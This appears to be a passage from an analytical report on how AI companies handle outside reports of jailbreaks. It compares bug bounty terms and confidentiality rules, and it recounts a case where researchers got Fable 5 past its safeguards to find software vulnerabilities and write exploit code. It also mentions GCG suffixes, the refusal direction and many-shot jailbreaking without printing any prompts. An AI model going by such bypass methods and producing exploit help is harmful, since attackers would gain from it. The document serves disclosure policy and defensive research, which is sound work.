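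Governments may have contributed too. Three of the vendors with the most developed policies cite voluntary frameworks such as the commitments AI companies made to the White House in 2023. Bug bounty platforms also added categories for flaws in language models, so researchers could report them even to companies that had not changed their own rules.

Some of the dates are doubtful too. Piao and colleagues date a note on prompt injection by Asana, a maker of workplace software, to March 2020 in one place and June 2020 in another. Both dates look wrong, because the term "prompt injection" did not come into use until 2022. A two-year error in one policy would not change the general trend, but it matters for any claim about which came first.

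Three vendors link to academic references in their material for testers, which is some direct evidence that research has helped shape what those companies tell outsiders about AI flaws. Showing a broader influence would require matching individual policy changes to individual papers, ideally using the companies' own records of why they made each change.

### Current terms at the largest developers

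The study's data end in August 2025, and several of the largest developers have since revised their terms. OpenAI (2026) launched a public Safety Bug Bounty in March for risks that don't count as ordinary security flaws. For example, it accepts reports of hidden text that can hijack another person's AI agent at least half the time. Jailbreaks are out of scope, but OpenAI may make an exception for a flaw that leads directly to user harm and has a specific fix.

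In July, OpenAI (2026) turned a temporary bounty for biological risks into an ongoing private program. It pays for universal jailbreaks, defined here as those that get the model to answer every question in a fixed biosafety set. Anthropic also excludes jailbreaks from its general bug bounty but invites people to report them by email. After releasing its Fable 5 model, Anthropic opened a separate program for jailbreaks that could help with cyberattacks.

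Google announced a reward program for AI flaws in October 2025 that excluded jailbreaks, according to SecurityWeek's *Google Offers Up to $20,000 in New AI Bug Bounty Program*. Users can report jailbreaks through the product instead, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Google Launches AI Bug Bounty with $30,000 Top Reward*. The figures in the two headlines may differ because Google's general rules multiply a reward by 1.5 for an exceptional report, which would raise $20,000 to $30,000.

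| Program | Date of terms | Jailbreaks in scope? | Payment for jailbreaks | Publication and confidentiality | Legal protection |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, general bug bounty | May 2026 | No, but reportable by email | None | Publication only after Anthropic's written confirmation | Promise not to sue over good-faith research |
| Anthropic, Fable 5 program | July 2026 | Yes, if they concern cyberattacks | – | – | – |
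| OpenAI, Safety Bug Bounty | March 2026 | No, with case-by-case exceptions | Case by case | – | – |
| OpenAI, Bio Bounty | July 2026 | Only universal ones for biological risks | $50,000 | Confidentiality agreement | – |
| Google, AI reward program | October 2025 | No | None | Reasonable advance notice, under general rules from early 2025 | No explicit promise in the general rules |

A dash means that the company's announcement doesn't address the point, although the program's full terms may.

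Piao and colleagues count Microsoft and Meta among nine "active supporters", companies that encourage AI reports and explain how they judge them. Microsoft changed its AI terms more often than any other vendor, mainly to adjust rewards, and has a separate severity scale for AI flaws. Meta excludes problems that testers can't reproduce consistently, which could rule out a jailbreak that works only some of the time. Active supporters don't necessarily accept jailbreaks, since Google is one of the nine and doesn't accept them.

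OpenAI's program for biological risks has the strictest confidentiality terms. In April 2026, they covered all prompts, model responses, findings and communications, according to OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program*. The program then paid its full $25,000 reward only to the first person whose prompt got answers to all five test questions. Anyone who found another such prompt later might have received neither the full reward nor permission to publish.

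OpenAI's public program would not normally pay a team that discovered an attack like GCG today. The team could earn $50,000 if it joined the private program and its suffix passed the test, but it would then need OpenAI's permission to publish the paper and code, so any defenses that other researchers built in response would also depend on that permission. Academics who need publications may prefer to stay out of the private program, warn the company privately and then publish.

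Anthropic's general terms are looser but leave Anthropic in control of the timing. The company supports researchers' right to publish vulnerabilities, but asks them not to tell anyone about a vulnerability until it gives written permission. The policy sets no deadline for this. Researchers may still report similar flaws to other companies, which is useful when a jailbreak also works on those companies' models.

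Legal protection is harder to compare. Anthropic promises not to sue over research that follows its rules, but reserves the right to decide whether someone acted in good faith. Jailbreaks are outside the program's scope, so it is unclear whether the promise covers research on them. Google's general rules only require researchers not to break the law or disrupt data that isn't theirs. Among the vendors Piao and colleagues studied, 67% of policies that mention AI offer some legal protection, compared with 18% of policies that don't mention it.

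Excluding jailbreaks from the normal security process also leaves gaps in the public record. Companies and researchers identify ordinary software flaws by CVE numbers, which let anyone look up a flaw and its history. OpenAI's policy on assigning these numbers does not cover jailbreaks, so outsiders have no routine way to learn when someone reported a jailbreak or OpenAI fixed it.

### What changed after outside reports

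In the best-documented recent case, a report led to a new safeguard within weeks. Anthropic released Fable 5 on June 9, 2026. Amazon researchers found a way around its safeguards that led the model to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. After learning of the report, the US government imposed export controls on June 12 that barred foreign nationals from using Fable 5 and a related model. Anthropic couldn't check users' nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone.

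According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the company then trained a new filter, which it calls a classifier, to recognize the reported technique. The classifier blocked the technique in more than 99% of cases but also flagged more harmless requests during ordinary programming. The government lifted the controls on June 30, and Fable 5 returned the next day.

This case shows that a company can turn an outside report into a specific defense in less than three weeks. It is weaker evidence about what a report achieves without outside pressure, because Anthropic was dealing with a suspended product and a government order. Anthropic's tests suggested that the jailbreak was minor, since several less capable models found the same vulnerabilities and every model tested could write the same demonstration code. Without the order, Anthropic might have given the report a much lower priority.

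The fix was also narrow, and Anthropic reported the 99% figure for the technique that Amazon's researchers described, so the figure doesn't show how well the classifier handles others. Because the researchers used prompts, the case is little evidence of how companies respond to white-box attacks.

Anthropic has also paid outsiders to attack safeguards before release. In 2024, it offered up to $15,000 for new universal jailbreaks and gave participants access to a safety system it had not yet deployed. The following year, it raised the maximum to $25,000 for a later set of classifiers. This kind of testing can improve a product before the public uses it, which a paper about a released model can't do.

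Anthropic also opened a demonstration of its classifiers to the public in February 2025, and within about a week participants had found at least one universal jailbreak. This clearly showed a remaining weakness. Its effect on the product is less clear, because Anthropic was already revising the classifiers to reduce their cost and to make them refuse fewer harmless requests.

Other reports have had much less effect. Piao and colleagues describe an earlier case in which Nicholas Boucher and Ross Anderson told several companies that invisible characters could disrupt their language-processing systems. Boucher and Anderson received little response, and most of the companies did not fix the problem at the time. Those systems predate today's chatbots, but the case helps balance the Fable 5 one, because companies and researchers have more reason to publicize successful fixes than reports that led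 to no fix.

### How publicity affects a jailbreak's priority

Anthropic responded to the Fable 5 dispute by drafting a scale for the severity of jailbreaks that help with cyberattacks, with feedback from Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. The scale has five levels and adds up scores for four things:

- How far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond existing tools.
- How many different tasks it works on.
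- How little effort it takes to turn into an attack.
- How easily an attacker can find out about it.

A jailbreak that is already public gets the full score on the last of these, while one that a trusted reporter keeps confidential gets zero. One of Anthropic's examples of the highest level is a publicly shared prompt that disables safety behavior across many offensive tasks (Mitchell, 2026, *Anthropic widens Fable 5 safeguards & rates jailbreaks*).

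It makes sense to give public jailbreaks higher priority, since more people can misuse them. But because publishing an attack can raise its priority, a researcher who feels ignored would have a reason to publish. The same incentive exists in other software, where vendors also patch faster once a flaw is public. Anthropic can raise a score above the calculated level if it thinks the scale understates the danger, so it could still treat a serious private report as urgent.

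If a jailbreak gives attackers nothing new, Anthropic assigns it the lowest level, regardless of publicity or its other scores. OpenAI similarly excludes jailbreaks that only produce information that is easy to find with a search engine, and Google's *Abuse Vulnerability Reward Program Rules* exclude harmful uses of AI that are already possible with other tools.

Arditi and colleagues used the same counterfactual reasoning to defend publishing the refusal direction. A jailbreak's score depends on what else is available at the time. Anthropic illustrates this with Log4Shell, a serious software flaw discovered in 2021. A jailbreak that let a model find the flaw before anyone else would have been severe, but one that lets a model find it now would score zero because ordinary scanners already detect it.

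### Attacks that companies discover themselves

Before publishing its 2024 paper on many-shot jailbreaking, an attack that uses very long prompts, Anthropic briefed other AI developers about it. This gave them time to test their own models, and outside researchers still got a paper they could work from. The approach had most of the benefits of both private and public disclosure, but smaller developers that Anthropic didn't brief learned about the attack only when the paper came out.

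Private sharing can also replace publication. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that includes several of the largest AI developers, lets its members exchange information about threats and vulnerabilities. Anthropic has separately promised to tell the US government about significant jailbreaks and to share the safeguards it builds in response, so that officials can test them. These arrangements spread knowledge beyond one company, but academics and developers who aren't part of them may learn nothing.

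Companies can also stop their employees from publishing research. The Financial Times reported in April 2025 that Google DeepMind had tightened its review of research before publication. A stricter review could stop researchers from releasing a dangerous attack before anyone has a defense. It could also protect a company's reputation or its lead over competitors, and outsiders can't easily tell which motive led to a delay.

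Internal review makes the effect of publishing harder to measure. If companies increasingly keep attacks to themselves, counts of published papers will reflect less of what they know. A defense might seem to come from a public paper when a private discovery came first. A company might also start working on a defense after reading a paper and never mention the paper.

### The case for reporting privately, and its limits

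The clearest advantage of private reporting is that it gives the company time to respond before attackers can copy the jailbreak. The company can train a filter and check whether anyone is already using the technique. Copying a working prompt takes no skill, so for a closed model, a short delay before publication could prevent some misuse with little harm to defenders.

A permanent confidentiality agreement is harder to defend on these grounds. Once a company has fixed a jailbreak, the risk to its own users is much smaller, and continued secrecy mainly keeps the knowledge from everyone else. The exceptions are when the same attack still works on other models or when the reported prompts themselves contain dangerous information. Both may apply to OpenAI's bounty for biological risks. Even then, a company could publish the type of weakness a tester found and how long the fix took without revealing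 the prompt.

Secrecy also limits independent checks. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested Fable 5's old and new safeguards and, according to Anthropic, found them extremely strong. But other researchers can't rerun the reported attack or try variations on it. Many published defenses have failed when outsiders retested them, and a company that keeps an attack and its defense private avoids such retests, even if its own testing is honest.

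Other developers also lose out, because many jailbreaks transfer between models and a fix at one company can leave the same weakness in its competitors' products. Piao and colleagues note that someone who finds a flaw in a product built on another company's model may not know which company made the model, and the seller may be unable to repair the flaw. They suggest that sellers either forward reports of these flaws or name their suppliers.

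The case for private reporting is weaker for open-weight models. The developer can't recall copies people have downloaded, and businesses that run them can add a filter only if someone tells them about the attack. Fine-tuning can already remove the safeguards, so keeping one more method secret protects very little.

Advance notice is still useful when an attack discovered on an open-weight model also works on closed ones, as GCG did. It could also help if a new method made removing safeguards much easier, because websites that host models would have time to prepare. But in most cases there is no fix for existing copies, so a delay has no obvious end date.
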